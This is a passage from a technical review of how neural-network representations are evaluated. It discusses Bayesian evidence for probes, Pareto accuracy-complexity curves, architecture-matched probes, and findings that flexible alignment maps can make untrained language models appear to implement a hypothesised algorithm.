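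In probing, this procedure gives each representation its own probe architecture and weight decay, which can change the ranking. Suppose representation A needs 120 bits with a linear probe and 150 with a non-linear one, while B needs 200 bits with a linear probe and 100 with a non-linear one. A ranks higher if only linear probes are allowed. If each representation gets its best probe, B ranks higher, with 100 bits against A's 120, and B's score already includes the extra complexity of its non-linear probe.

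### Results over the 28 tasks

The tasks involve labelling single words, links between pairs of words, and whole sentences. Immer and Torroba Hennigen compared random representations with pretrained ones, including BERT and fastText. FastText is older and much simpler than BERT. It gives a word the same vector in every sentence and builds that vector partly from short pieces of the word's spelling.

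Random representations never score higher than pretrained ones. Any sensible score should pass this check, though Voita and Titov's variational code narrowly failed a similar one on coreference.

The probe with the highest evidence varied with the task and the representation. For BERT, it was non-linear on some tasks. This is relevant to the old dispute about linear probes, because banning non-linear probes would put BERT at a disadvantage on those tasks. It also shows that the Occam penalty does not simply select the smallest probe.

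FastText beat BERT on some morphosyntactic tasks, which involve labelling a word's grammatical features, such as number or tense. This is plausibly because word endings often mark these features, and fastText's vectors use spelling directly. BERT may still contain the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

### Evidence as a codelength

The negative log evidence is itself a codelength for the labels. In the cutoff example, an evidence of 0.164 is 2.6 bits, against 4 bits for the lookup table. The connection with the online code is also close. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, use the fact that the log evidence is a sum of predictions made one at a time:

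```
log p(y_1, …, y_n) = Σ log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_(i−1))
```

The cutoff family needs 0.43, 0.55, 1.37 and 0.26 bits for the labels no, no, yes and yes. The third label takes the most bits because it is the first yes, and the fourth takes the fewest because the earlier labels have already ruled out most other cutoffs. The lookup table needs 1 bit for each label, since one number's label gives no information about the next number's.

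The online code is a similar sum, but the exact Bayesian version averages over all settings of the probe and updates after every label. Its total does not depend on the order of the labels. Lyle and colleagues show that if each prediction comes from one setting, drawn at random according to its probability given the labels so far, the expected codelength is at least the negative log evidence. The excess is the sum of how far each new label shifts the distribution over settings. For linear models and infinitely wide networks, ordinary gradient descent can produce these draws. For finite networks, the link between evidence and training speed is based on experiments, and Lotfi and colleagues dispute that faster training generally means higher evidence.

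The variational code is longer than the negative log evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution Alice uses for the weights to the true posterior, the distribution over weights given the labels. If the posterior is a bell curve, Alice can match it and the gap disappears. For example, describing a weight of 1, give or take 0.1, takes 3.3 bits in the variational code, and weights drawn from that range fit the labels 0.7 bits worse on average than the best weight. The total is the 4.0 bits found above. The match is poor for large networks, and Lyle and colleagues describe the variational bounds that scale to them as too loose for choosing between models.

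### How far the prior decides the score

As with the variational code, the choice of prior changes the score even when the fitted probe stays the same. The textbook chapter *Bayes factors* describes such comparisons as highly sensitive to prior assumptions. In the one-weight example, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the code length from 4.0 to 6.7 bits, although the fitted weight and its predictions hardly change. The same change would add about 2,600 bits for a probe with 1,000 such weights but only 26 for a probe with 10, so a careless prior can reverse the ranking of a large probe and a small one.

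Tuning the weight decay removes much of this arbitrariness because the prior's width is then fitted to the data. But the investigator still decides that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero and which weights share a width. The score also doesn't penalize this tuning. Choosing the best of ten architectures would add at most 3.3 bits to a codelength, but fully accounting for the weight decay would require averaging over its possible values. This omission matters little with one value per layer of a small probe, but it matters more as the number of tuned values grows. Immer and colleagues tuned about 400 in one image network. Lotfi and colleagues show that maximising the evidence in this way can overfit.

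Lotfi and colleagues also object more broadly that the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well it will predict new data. A family with a very wide prior can predict badly at first, learn quickly, and end up with the better model, yet its early errors keep its evidence low. They suggest a conditional version that leaves out the first terms of the sum and scores only the later labels. This version tracks performance on new data more closely, but its drawback for judging explainers is that the omitted terms contain much of the penalty for complexity.

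### Errors in the approximation

Different versions of the Laplace approximation can give quite different log evidence for the same architecture and data. Immer and colleagues report the following values for image classification, in nats per training example. They trained a separate network for each version, so the differences reflect both the estimate and the weight decay selected using it.

| Dataset and network | Kronecker-factored | Diagonal |
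|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.158 | −0.553 |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.064 | −0.134 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | −0.468 | −0.756 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | −0.401 | −0.570 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.967 | −1.359 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | −0.717 | −0.876 |

The architectures rank in the same order within each column, but comparing scores from different columns can reverse that order. On FashionMNIST, the fully connected network under the Kronecker-factored version (−0.468) appears to beat the convolutional one under the diagonal version (−0.570), although the convolutional network scores higher when both networks are scored with the same version. An investigator who used an accurate approximation for small probes and a less accurate one for large probes could therefore accidentally create a preference for small probes.

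The approximation can also affect the fitted network. On a small dataset of yacht measurements, the average test loss was 5.89 with the most detailed version, 2.43 with another and 1.48 with the Kronecker-factored one. The most detailed version did best overall across the eight datasets, so this failure would have been hard to predict.

Using a single peak is another source of error, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists it among the main criticisms. A linear probe with a bell-shaped prior has only one peak, but a probe with a hidden layer has many, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves its predictions unchanged. Ten hidden neurons with different functions produce 3.6 million equivalent peaks, and counting only one understates the evidence by up to 22 bits. With 1,000 such neurons, the figure is about 8,500 bits. This error lowers the scores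 of non-linear probes, so it cannot explain why BERT's best probe was sometimes non-linear.

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter in practice. Immer and colleagues ranked about 40 networks on each of three datasets. The rank correlation between estimated evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 69% on FashionMNIST, where the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one. That is a fault if the goal is to find the most accurate model, but it might suit an investigator who wants to penalize complexity. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the Laplace estimate is poorly suited to choosing architectures in modern deep learning, and found cases where evidence and performance on new data were negatively correlated. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* still judges the estimate a reasonable approach overall.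 Probes are usually far smaller than the networks in this dispute, which should make the errors less of a problem, although the yacht result came from a network with only 50 hidden neurons.

### Ease of learning and use by the network

Even an exact value for the evidence would not show whether the network uses the property, and other probing scores have the same limit. A better inductive bias for a task means only that a probe learns the task more readily from the representation, and the integral does not involve the network's later layers or its output. FastText, for example, scored above BERT on some tasks that label properties such as a word's number or tense, although it supplies only a vector for each word and has no later layers that could compute with those properties.

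Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) study inductive bias using the whole model. They adapt a pretrained model to small synthetic datasets generated from a postulated world model, such as Newtonian mechanics, and check whether it extrapolates from the data as the world model would. In several domains, models that excelled at their training task did not favour the underlying world model when adapted to new tasks. This test reveals more about the model's own tendencies than a probe does, but it measures what the model would learn next and doesn't show which steps it performs now.

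### Comparing mechanistic hypotheses by evidence

Bayesian comparison seems well suited to mechanistic hypotheses, because scientists have used it to compare rival explanations in other fields. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit, which Newtonian gravity did not fully explain. An undiscovered planet or a modified law of gravity could account for the anomaly, but either could also have accounted for many other orbits. General relativity was compatible with far fewer orbits, so its evidence was much higher. Similarly, a causal graph that fits a network through a rotation should have higher evidence than one that fits only through a very flexible map, since such a map could also fit the graph to many other networks.

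The same calculation works for a single hypothesis. The labels are the outputs that the graph predicts for a set of swaps, θ is the alignment map, and the investigator averages the network's probability for those outputs over a prior on maps. She can then compare rotations with non-linear maps on the same labels. The penalty for a rotation would be small. A parameter's uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of swaps, n, so each parameter adds about half of log2 n bits. With 16 numbers in the hidden state and 1,280,000 swaps, the rotation's 120 parameters would add about 1,200 bits, while guessing the outputs would take about 1.28 million. Swaps are easy to generate, so even a much larger map could save more bits than its parameters add if it kept predicting new swaps correctly.

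Comparing two graphs is harder because they predict different outputs for some of the same swaps, so each graph's evidence is the probability of a different set of labels. A ratio of evidence shows how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another only when both hypotheses are scored on the same data. An investigator could compare how much each set of labels compresses, but that would not be a Bayesian test between the graphs.

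Little work from 2025 and 2026 appears to apply Bayesian evidence to circuits or alignment maps. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual standard, which counts a circuit as faithful if the model's behaviour persists when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) scores circuits by how often they reproduce the intact model's answers on unseen prompts, including its wrong answers. Neither criterion penalizes a circuit for the number of circuits that the search could have returned. Choosing 10 components out of 100 already gives about 17 trillion candidates, and a Bayesian comparison would have to spread its prior over all of them.

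## Accuracy and complexity plotted as a curve

Description length and Bayesian evidence both combine a map's accuracy and complexity into a single number, so the choice of code or prior determines how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy can justify. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) instead train many probes on each representation, plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity, and compare the resulting curves.

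They argue that accuracy and complexity are each misleading on their own. Suppose an investigator looks only for the most accurate probe. Under a weak assumption, BERT's hidden states contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and so does any other representation that takes the whole sentence into account. A perfect probe would therefore score equally well on all of them and would not show how BERT differs from the rest.

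If a researcher considers only simple probes, the most accurate representation is one that just identifies the word. A one-hot representation gives each word in the vocabulary its own vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. With the simplest linear probes, it predicted parts of speech more accurately than BERT in all five languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested. A word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe cannot use much else.

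### Dominance and hypervolume

One probe dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better in one of these respects. The Pareto curve joins the probes that no other probe dominates. Here is an invented example with four probes:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy | On the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 75% | No, probe 2 dominates it |
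| 4 | 8 | 90% | Yes |

To summarise a curve, Pimentel and colleagues use its hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define this as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. For probes, the region is the area under the curve, and the reference point is zero accuracy at the highest complexity the investigator allows. With a limit of 10, the area is:

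```
(3 − 1) × 0.6 + (8 − 3) × 0.8 + (10 − 8) × 0.9 = 7.0
```

Dividing by the limit gives a hypervolume of 0.70, and Probe 3 adds nothing to it. A curve that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. Pimentel and colleagues still advise against publishing hypervolumes without the curves, because that would again reduce the comparison to one number.

### Measuring a probe's complexity

For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity from the weights. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, W, to get a score for each tag. The rank of W is the number of independent directions in the hidden state that the probe uses, so a probe of rank 1 reduces each hidden state to a single number before it chooses a tag. The nuclear norm is the sum of W's singular values, which give how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each direction. It is easier to control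 in training than the rank, because the investigator can simply add it to the loss:

```
loss = Σ −log p(tag_i | hidden state_i) + λ × (nuclear norm of W)
```

A larger λ produces a simpler probe. For every combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different values of λ and 50 with different limits on the rank.

The nuclear norm may make one-hot vectors look simpler than they are. Pimentel and colleagues train these vectors along with the probe, while keeping all other representations fixed, but the norm measures only W. The vectors can therefore hold some of what is learned without adding to the measured complexity.

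Like weight decay, this penalty amounts to a prior, so Pimentel and colleagues add a measure that needs no prior and applies to any kind of probe. They shuffle the labels in the training data, train the same architecture on the shuffled data, and use its training accuracy as its complexity. A probe that can memorise 40% of the shuffled labels has a complexity of 0.4. In a stricter version, they also shuffle the words so that the probe cannot use the structure of real sentences to memorise the labels.

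These labels vary between occurrences of the same word, unlike the tags in a control task. A probe therefore can't learn a rule from them that applies to new sentences, so how much it has memorised can be measured only on the training data.

This measure depends on the representation as well as the probe. FastText gives "dog" the same vector in every sentence, so no probe can memorise two different labels for it. BERT's hidden state for "dog" changes with the sentence, so a probe with the same architecture can memorise more labels from BERT's hidden states and counts as more complex.

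### BERT and fastText on three tasks

The experiments covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. The first task was part-of-speech labelling. The second was dependency-arc labelling, in which the probe receives two grammatically linked words and labels the link, for example as subject or object. The third was full dependency parsing, in which the probe finds the word that each word in the sentence depends on. The table gives hypervolumes for BERT and fastText, in that order.

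| | Parts of speech, nuclear norm | Parts of speech, rank | Parts of speech, shuffled labels | Arc labels, shuffled labels | Parsing, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
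| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

For predicting parts of speech, fastText and one-hot vectors together dominated BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was best for complex ones. The results also depended on how complexity was measured. In Finnish, fastText led under the nuclear norm, BERT led under rank, and the two tied when the measure was a probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels.

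On arc labelling, BERT matched or beat fastText in every language, usually by a little. Its lead was larger on parsing, except in Marathi, where fastText was slightly ahead. In English, fastText scored 0.40 on parsing, barely above the 0.39 for random word vectors, while BERT scored 0.57.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the two labelling tasks are too easy to show what a representation contains. A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag in the training data is right 86% of the time in English, and between 72% and 87% across the five languages. For arc labels, a similar table is right 58% to 68% of the time. Simple probes also did about as well as complex ones on both tasks, so there was little trade-off between accuracy and complexity to plot.

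This argument may be circular. Pimentel and colleagues found fastText's success counter-intuitive, then recommended a task on which BERT mostly wins. The lookup figures are better support because they do not depend on which representation performs better.

### When the curves cross

Dominance gives no ranking when two curves cross. Suppose representation A has the curve from the four-probe example, while representation B reaches 75% with a probe of complexity 1 and never improves. B is better if the investigator allows only complexities below 3, and A is better above that. Hypervolume does rank them, but the order depends on the limit and the scale:

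| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Limit of 10 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Limit of 20 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Limit of 10, logarithmic scale from 1 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Probe 4 is ten points more accurate than probe 2. With a limit of 10, that lead counts over only two units of complexity, but with a limit of 20 it counts over 12. The choice of limit therefore affects how accuracy is weighed against complexity, and the curve was meant to avoid setting such a weight. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that multiplying an axis by a constant cannot change the ranking, but a logarithmic scale can, because it stretches the low-complexity end of the axis.

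Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have the same problem. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) reports that hypervolume can be highly sensitive to the reference point. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) argues that if neither of two sets dominates the other, any score that ranks them assumes something about the user's preferences. Its example compares two collections of software tests that trade the share of code tested against cost. The second has the higher hypervolume, 0.77 against 0.43, but a user who needs to test all the code should choose the first, which does so at a cost of 450, compared with 500 for the second.

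A probe's nuclear norm has no natural maximum, so Pimentel and colleagues had to set a limit, which was 400 for the two labelling tasks. Memorisation accuracy needs no such limit because it cannot exceed 1, but the investigator still chooses to treat equal increases in memorisation as equally important across the scale.

Sometimes the curves do not cross, so the ranking does not depend on the complexity at which the methods are compared. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) compared two ways of probing BERT. One adds a small neural network on top of the hidden states. The other adds no hidden layer and searches for a subset of BERT's own weights that performs the task with the rest set to zero. They measured complexity in bits, with one bit for each group of weights that the search can keep or remove. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every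 complexity, even when they counted each weight of the added network as only one bit, which favors that network.

On parts of speech and parsing, the subnetwork probe stayed accurate with 72 bits, one for each of 72 large weight matrices, while the added network's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. But the 72 bits don't count the final classifier, which both probes train. For parts of speech, this classifier is a linear layer that could serve as a probe by itself. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but 72 bits is far too low a figure for the explainer's total complexity.

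### Probes built like the network's own components

An investigator doesn't need to set an exchange rate between accuracy and complexity if she has an independent reason to allow some probes and exclude others. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) base that reason on the network itself. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract from its input should have exactly the same architecture as that component. The probe is therefore linear for a final layer that applies a linear map and turns the results into probabilities, but it may be more expressive for other components.

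They tested it on attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. A head uses two matrices to calculate how much weight each word gives to every other word. The probe is a new head of the same size. Its matrices start out random, and it learns to put high weight on grammatical links. The probability it gives a parse tree is the product of the weights along the tree's links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

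The score, called V-information, is the number of bits that the hidden states save in describing the tree, when V is the set of functions the component can compute:

```
V-information = bits needed without the hidden states − bits needed with them
```

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used a deep neural network to estimate that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its parse tree. Their probe extracted 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted 89% from ALBERT and 82% from RoBERTa, both relatives of BERT, but far less from an untrained network. A stricter probe, whose two matrices had to be identical, recovered only 23 bits from the best English layer. Researchers who use such probes would underestimate what an attention head could extract.

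The 28.0 bits are an upper limit on what one head could use. When Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues put BERT's own attention weights into the same formula, none of the heads produced weights that closely resembled parse trees. The heads might each use some of the links, but the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses this information at all. Investigators applying the principle must also know which component matters, and several components may read the same hidden state.

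### Maps that link one brain to another

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they test whether an artificial network is a good model of a brain. They fit a map from the network's activations to recorded neural responses and must decide how flexible that map can be. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose allowing only the smallest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible across a population. Under these maps, a model should be indistinguishable from another member of that population.

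Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial networks that differed only in their random seeds. Linear maps predicted one network's activations from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. But the networks were more similar than they had appeared, because their activations were almost linearly related just before each layer applied its non-linear function. The researchers therefore built a map that undoes the non-linear function, applies a linear map, and applies the function again. This was much more accurate than a linear map alone, and a seven-layer neural network fitted to a million activation patterns did not do substantially better.

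They also checked whether each kind of map could tell layers apart. Their measure, specificity, compares a, the average mismatch with the same layer in other networks, with b, the average mismatch with different layers:

```
specificity = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)
```

Matching individual neurons gave low specificity because even corresponding layers looked different. The seven-layer network made different layers look too similar. The map built around the non-linear function had the highest specificity, and Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and precise identification of mechanisms do not inherently conflict. The definition of specificity favors that conclusion, since a more accurate match between corresponding layers lowers *a* and so raises specificity. Even so, compared with that map, the seven-layer network's extra flexibility lowered specificity and left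 accuracy about the same.

An approximate version of the new map did best on recordings from 31 mice, but on human brain scans it did no better than a regularised linear map, perhaps because the scans are too coarse to show the effect of the non-linear function. Thobani and colleagues compared only a few kinds of map. Their ordering by strictness also doesn't rank the linear maps against the new ones, because one set of maps counts as stricter than another only if the other contains it, and neither of these sets contains the other.

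Applying the idea to mechanistic hypotheses would take a further step, because the population consists of copies of a network trained from different seeds, and a causal graph is not one of them. Maps that link two copies may be too strict or too flexible for linking a network to a graph.

### Strength and faithfulness in GPT-2 small

An investigator can plot interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) against the size of an alignment map, just as they can plot a probe's accuracy against the probe's complexity. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) vary the hypothesis instead of the map. They fine-tune GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers, and test several causal graphs. In one graph, the network adds X and Y first and then adds Z. Another, trivial graph computes the whole sum in a single step.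 It is perfectly faithful but gives no information about how the network reaches the answer.

In the middle layers, none of the other graphs was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different graphs explain different inputs. They define a hypothesis's strength as the share of inputs that it assigns to a non-trivial graph, and measure its faithfulness by IIA. To find a strong hypothesis at a chosen level of faithfulness, they:

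1. Rank the inputs for each graph by how well swaps between them and other inputs match its predictions.
2. Add inputs in that order for as long as the IIA among them stays at or above the chosen level.
3. Keep the graph that covers the most inputs, and repeat the process with the inputs that remain.
4. Assign any leftover inputs to the trivial graph.

They repeated the experiment with a task that has 64 possible inputs, each a short logical expression such as "not (not X and Y)". In one comparison at an IIA of 1, the single graphs covered half the inputs or fewer, and a combination covered 75%. In another at the same IIA, the single graphs covered less than half and the combination covered 88%. When they lowered the required IIA to 0.8, every graph covered all 64 inputs, so the plot could no longer distinguish accounts of the computation.

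Neither axis includes the information needed to assign inputs to graphs. With two graphs and the trivial one, there are 3^64 ways to assign the 64 inputs, and specifying one takes about 101 bits. Pîslar and colleagues also used the same swaps to choose the groups and to compute the final IIA, which favours inputs that matched a graph by chance. The procedure scores only swaps within a group, so it does not test swaps where the base and source belong to different graphs.

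## Random networks that appear to implement an algorithm

Whereas Pîslar and colleagues varied the hypothesis they tested, Sutter, Minder and colleagues kept it fixed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and made the alignment map more flexible. They proved that, with an unrestricted map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task and meets a few conditions. They then fitted flexible maps to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, and found that many of these networks also scored highly.

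### The theorem and its assumptions

A match here means an IIA of 1, even on swaps of several variables at once and on swaps whose source run was itself altered by earlier swaps. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes the network choose it outright, without a tie.
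4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, but some can fail. The first does not hold for hierarchical equality as they define it, because each object consists of four real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the real numbers in that range cannot all be listed. This matters little in practice, because a computer can store only finitely many of them. The paper proves that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, if the weights are random and rounding is ignored. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although earlier work found that this rarely happens.

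The second assumption matters most for what a map can do. The hand-made network for hierarchical equality violates it, because H1 and H2 are zero when x1 and x2 are both 0 and also when they are both 1. No map, however flexible, can match that layer to the hypothesis that it carries x1. Two base inputs that differ only in whether x1 and x2 are both 0 or both 1 have identical hidden states, so any swap affects them identically, but the hypothesis predicts different answers because x2 differs. Flexible maps are therefore limited when the network discards information, but not when it keeps information without using it.

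### The proof on a network with four possible inputs

An invented example shows how the proof works. The input is two bits, a and b, and the correct answer is Yes if they match. The network's hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the bits match and −1 if they differ, and the second is a copy of a. The rest of the network answers Yes if the first number is positive and ignores the second.

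So the network has already computed the answer at this layer. The hypothesis to be tested is that the layer carries a and the network has not yet compared it with b. This hypothesis predicts that after a swap, the network will answer Yes if the source's a matches the base's b.

No linear map can make this hypothesis fit. The source's hidden state minus the base's is (0, 1) both for a swap from source (1, 1) into base (0, 0) and for a swap from source (1, 0) into base (0, 1), so under a linear map both swaps change the base's hidden state by the same amount. But the hypothesis requires the first number to go from positive to negative in one case and from negative to positive in the other.

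A non-linear map can succeed by giving every hidden state a new code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input:

| Input (a, b) | Hidden state | Code | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) | No |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) | No |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | Yes |

The investigator assigns the first coordinate of the code to the variable a. Swapping it between two different inputs produces a mixed code, such as (4, 1), which no ordinary run produces. The inverse of the map has to turn this code into some hidden state, and nothing in the data restricts which one. The investigator can therefore look up the hypothesis's prediction and choose an unused hidden state that produces it:

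| Base | Source | Mixed code | Predicted answer | Hidden state chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | No, since 1 ≠ 0 | (−2, 41) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | Yes, since 1 = 1 | (2, 32) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | Yes, since 0 = 0 | (2, 23) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | No, since 0 ≠ 1 | (−2, 14) |

The other eight mixed codes work the same way, and IIA is 1. The map is invertible because every code has its own hidden state. The same codes would work equally well for the hypothesis that the layer carries b, which predicts the same answers in these four rows and the opposite answers for the other eight mixed codes.

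The general proof follows these steps one layer at a time. The network can reach only countably many hidden states and mixed codes. Because hidden states are made of real numbers, every output has uncountably many unused states, so one is always available to choose.

In this construction, the map does the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. It could use a table of answers, which needs n² − n entries for one swapped variable and n inputs. That is 12 entries in the example and 6,480 for the version of hierarchical equality with 81 inputs. But a map could also read both inputs from the mixed code, run the algorithm itself, and pick a hidden state with the right sign. Such a map would need no table and would work on swaps it was not fitted to.

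The fifth assumption is needed only for runs that no swap changes. The map and its inverse leave those runs unchanged, so any mistakes the network makes on them remain. Even if the example network answered all four inputs wrongly, the map could send the 12 mixed codes to hidden states that give the predicted answers. An untrained network can therefore reach a high IIA, although the theorem does not cover it.

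### Hierarchical equality with a reversible network as the map

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test whether training can, Sutter and colleagues trained three-layer networks on hierarchical equality until their accuracy exceeded 99%, and compared three kinds of map: a choice of individual neurons, a rotation, and a ten-layer reversible neural network.

With rotations, the pattern was the same as in the original DAS experiment. For the graph with both equalities, IIA dropped substantially at the third layer. With the reversible network, it was close to 1 at every layer.

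An investigator who used only rotations might conclude that the network has finished using the two equalities before the third layer. The second result undermines that conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite, because IIA would be high whether the third layer stores the equalities in a non-linear form or the map computes them from whatever the layer does store.

The untrained networks make the second possibility hard to dismiss. At the first layer, with eight of the 16 coordinates assigned to each variable, the most complex map exceeded 80% IIA on a network with random weights in the best of five runs. Guessing gives 50% on this task. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

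Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One of the two algorithms checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers True if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers True only if both checks succeed.

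One network was trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in particular neurons of its second layer. When the map was a choice of neurons or a rotation, the first algorithm scored a perfect IIA on this network and the second scored about 0.75. With the same maps, on a network trained on the second algorithm, the second algorithm scored perfectly and the first about 0.65. When the map was the reversible network, the two algorithms scored almost the same on the first network, and both scored perfectly on the other.

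This is stronger evidence than the results on ordinary trained networks, because the investigators knew which variables they had put into the layer. It is not conclusive, since training a network to hold one set of variables does not guarantee that the other set is absent. Still, the simpler maps, unlike the flexible one, picked out the algorithm the network had been trained to use.

### A hypothesis that stayed near 50%

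The flexible map did not make every hypothesis fit. The graph in which the network only carries x1 forward had an IIA of about 50% with all three kinds of map. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the trained network had discarded x1. They ran it on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. The hidden states therefore appear to contain the information needed for a perfect map.

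The reversible network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) never exceeded 0.55, even on the 1,280,000 swaps used to fit it. When fitted to only 1,000 swaps, it reached more than 0.99 on those same swaps. The researchers conclude that the network was probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes, though it could memorise a short list of swaps.

The distances between hidden states suggest why the function is so complicated. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance between any two inputs, separately for pairs that agree on both equalities and pairs that do not. Among raw inputs, the smallest distance was 0.085 for pairs that agree and 0.16 for the rest. In the third layer, it was 0.00033 for pairs that agree and 0.015 for the rest, so the ratio rose from about 2 to about 45. The network packs together inputs with the same equalities, so a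 map has to magnify tiny differences to recover x1.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That is fair for x1, but the maps for the two equalities could be learned even on an untrained network. The failure for x1 also depends on the size of the map and the number of swaps, so it shows only that this reversible network could not fit the hypothesis, though a larger one might.

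### Language models that cannot do the task

The second main experiment used indirect object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The hypothesis has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name introduced if the order is ABAB, and the first if it is ABBA. The scoring covers only these two names.

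Sutter and colleagues tested openly available Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They fitted each map to a million swaps at the middle layer, each replacing half of the map's coordinates. Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task. But when the map was a reversible network, IIA was near perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. The map also matched the algorithm to the fully trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately.

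Surprisingly, training lowered the scores of the two small models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the models' hidden states become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the order of the names. If so, IIA in these models depends more on how easily the map can separate hidden states than on whether the models can do the task.

They also followed the 410M model through training, using maps of different sizes. The model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000.

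| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Mostly near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches a perfect score as training advances |
| Rotation | Follows the model's own accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |

The table is in effect a series of accuracy-complexity curves, and comparing its rows gives information that no single row does. The eight-layer map cannot distinguish a trained model from a random one, but the complexity needed for a near-perfect score falls as the model learns, so training must change the hidden states in a way that suits the algorithm.

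Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because of the last row, where the rotation's score rises with the model's ability, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. A rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task itself.

Low scores can also mislead. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 410M models trained from five different seeds, the reversible network found no match for one model that had learned the task. They attribute this to poor tuning of the map. During fitting, IIA often stayed low for a long time and then jumped, so an investigator who stopped early would have rejected a hypothesis that would have fit after a little more training of the map. The near-perfect scores on untrained models depended on using the same names for fitting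 and testing.

### Untrained baselines and control tasks

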